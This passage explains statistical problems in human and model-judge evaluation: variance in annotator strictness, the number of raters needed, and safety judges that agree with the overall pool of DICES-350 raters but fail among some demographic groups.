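Annotators also differ in how strict they are, which affects every output they label. If strictness varies between annotators with a standard deviation of three points and two people split the 600 labels equally, these differences add a standard error of about 2.1 points, more than the sampling error of 1.8. Having the same two people label more outputs wouldn't reduce the error from strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' behaviour across items raised the best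 number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

A judge can also agree with the majority while misrepresenting a smaller group. Omar and colleagues tested this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups rated for safety. Four models passed on the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

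Collecting 100 labels per output is impractical for most evaluations of model behaviour, but the evaluator can ask whoever adjudicates the overlap to record whether the rubric settles each disagreement. If it does, one annotator made a mistake, and better training may prevent others. If it doesn't, the evaluator can rewrite the rubric to settle such cases or report contested outputs separately from clear violations.
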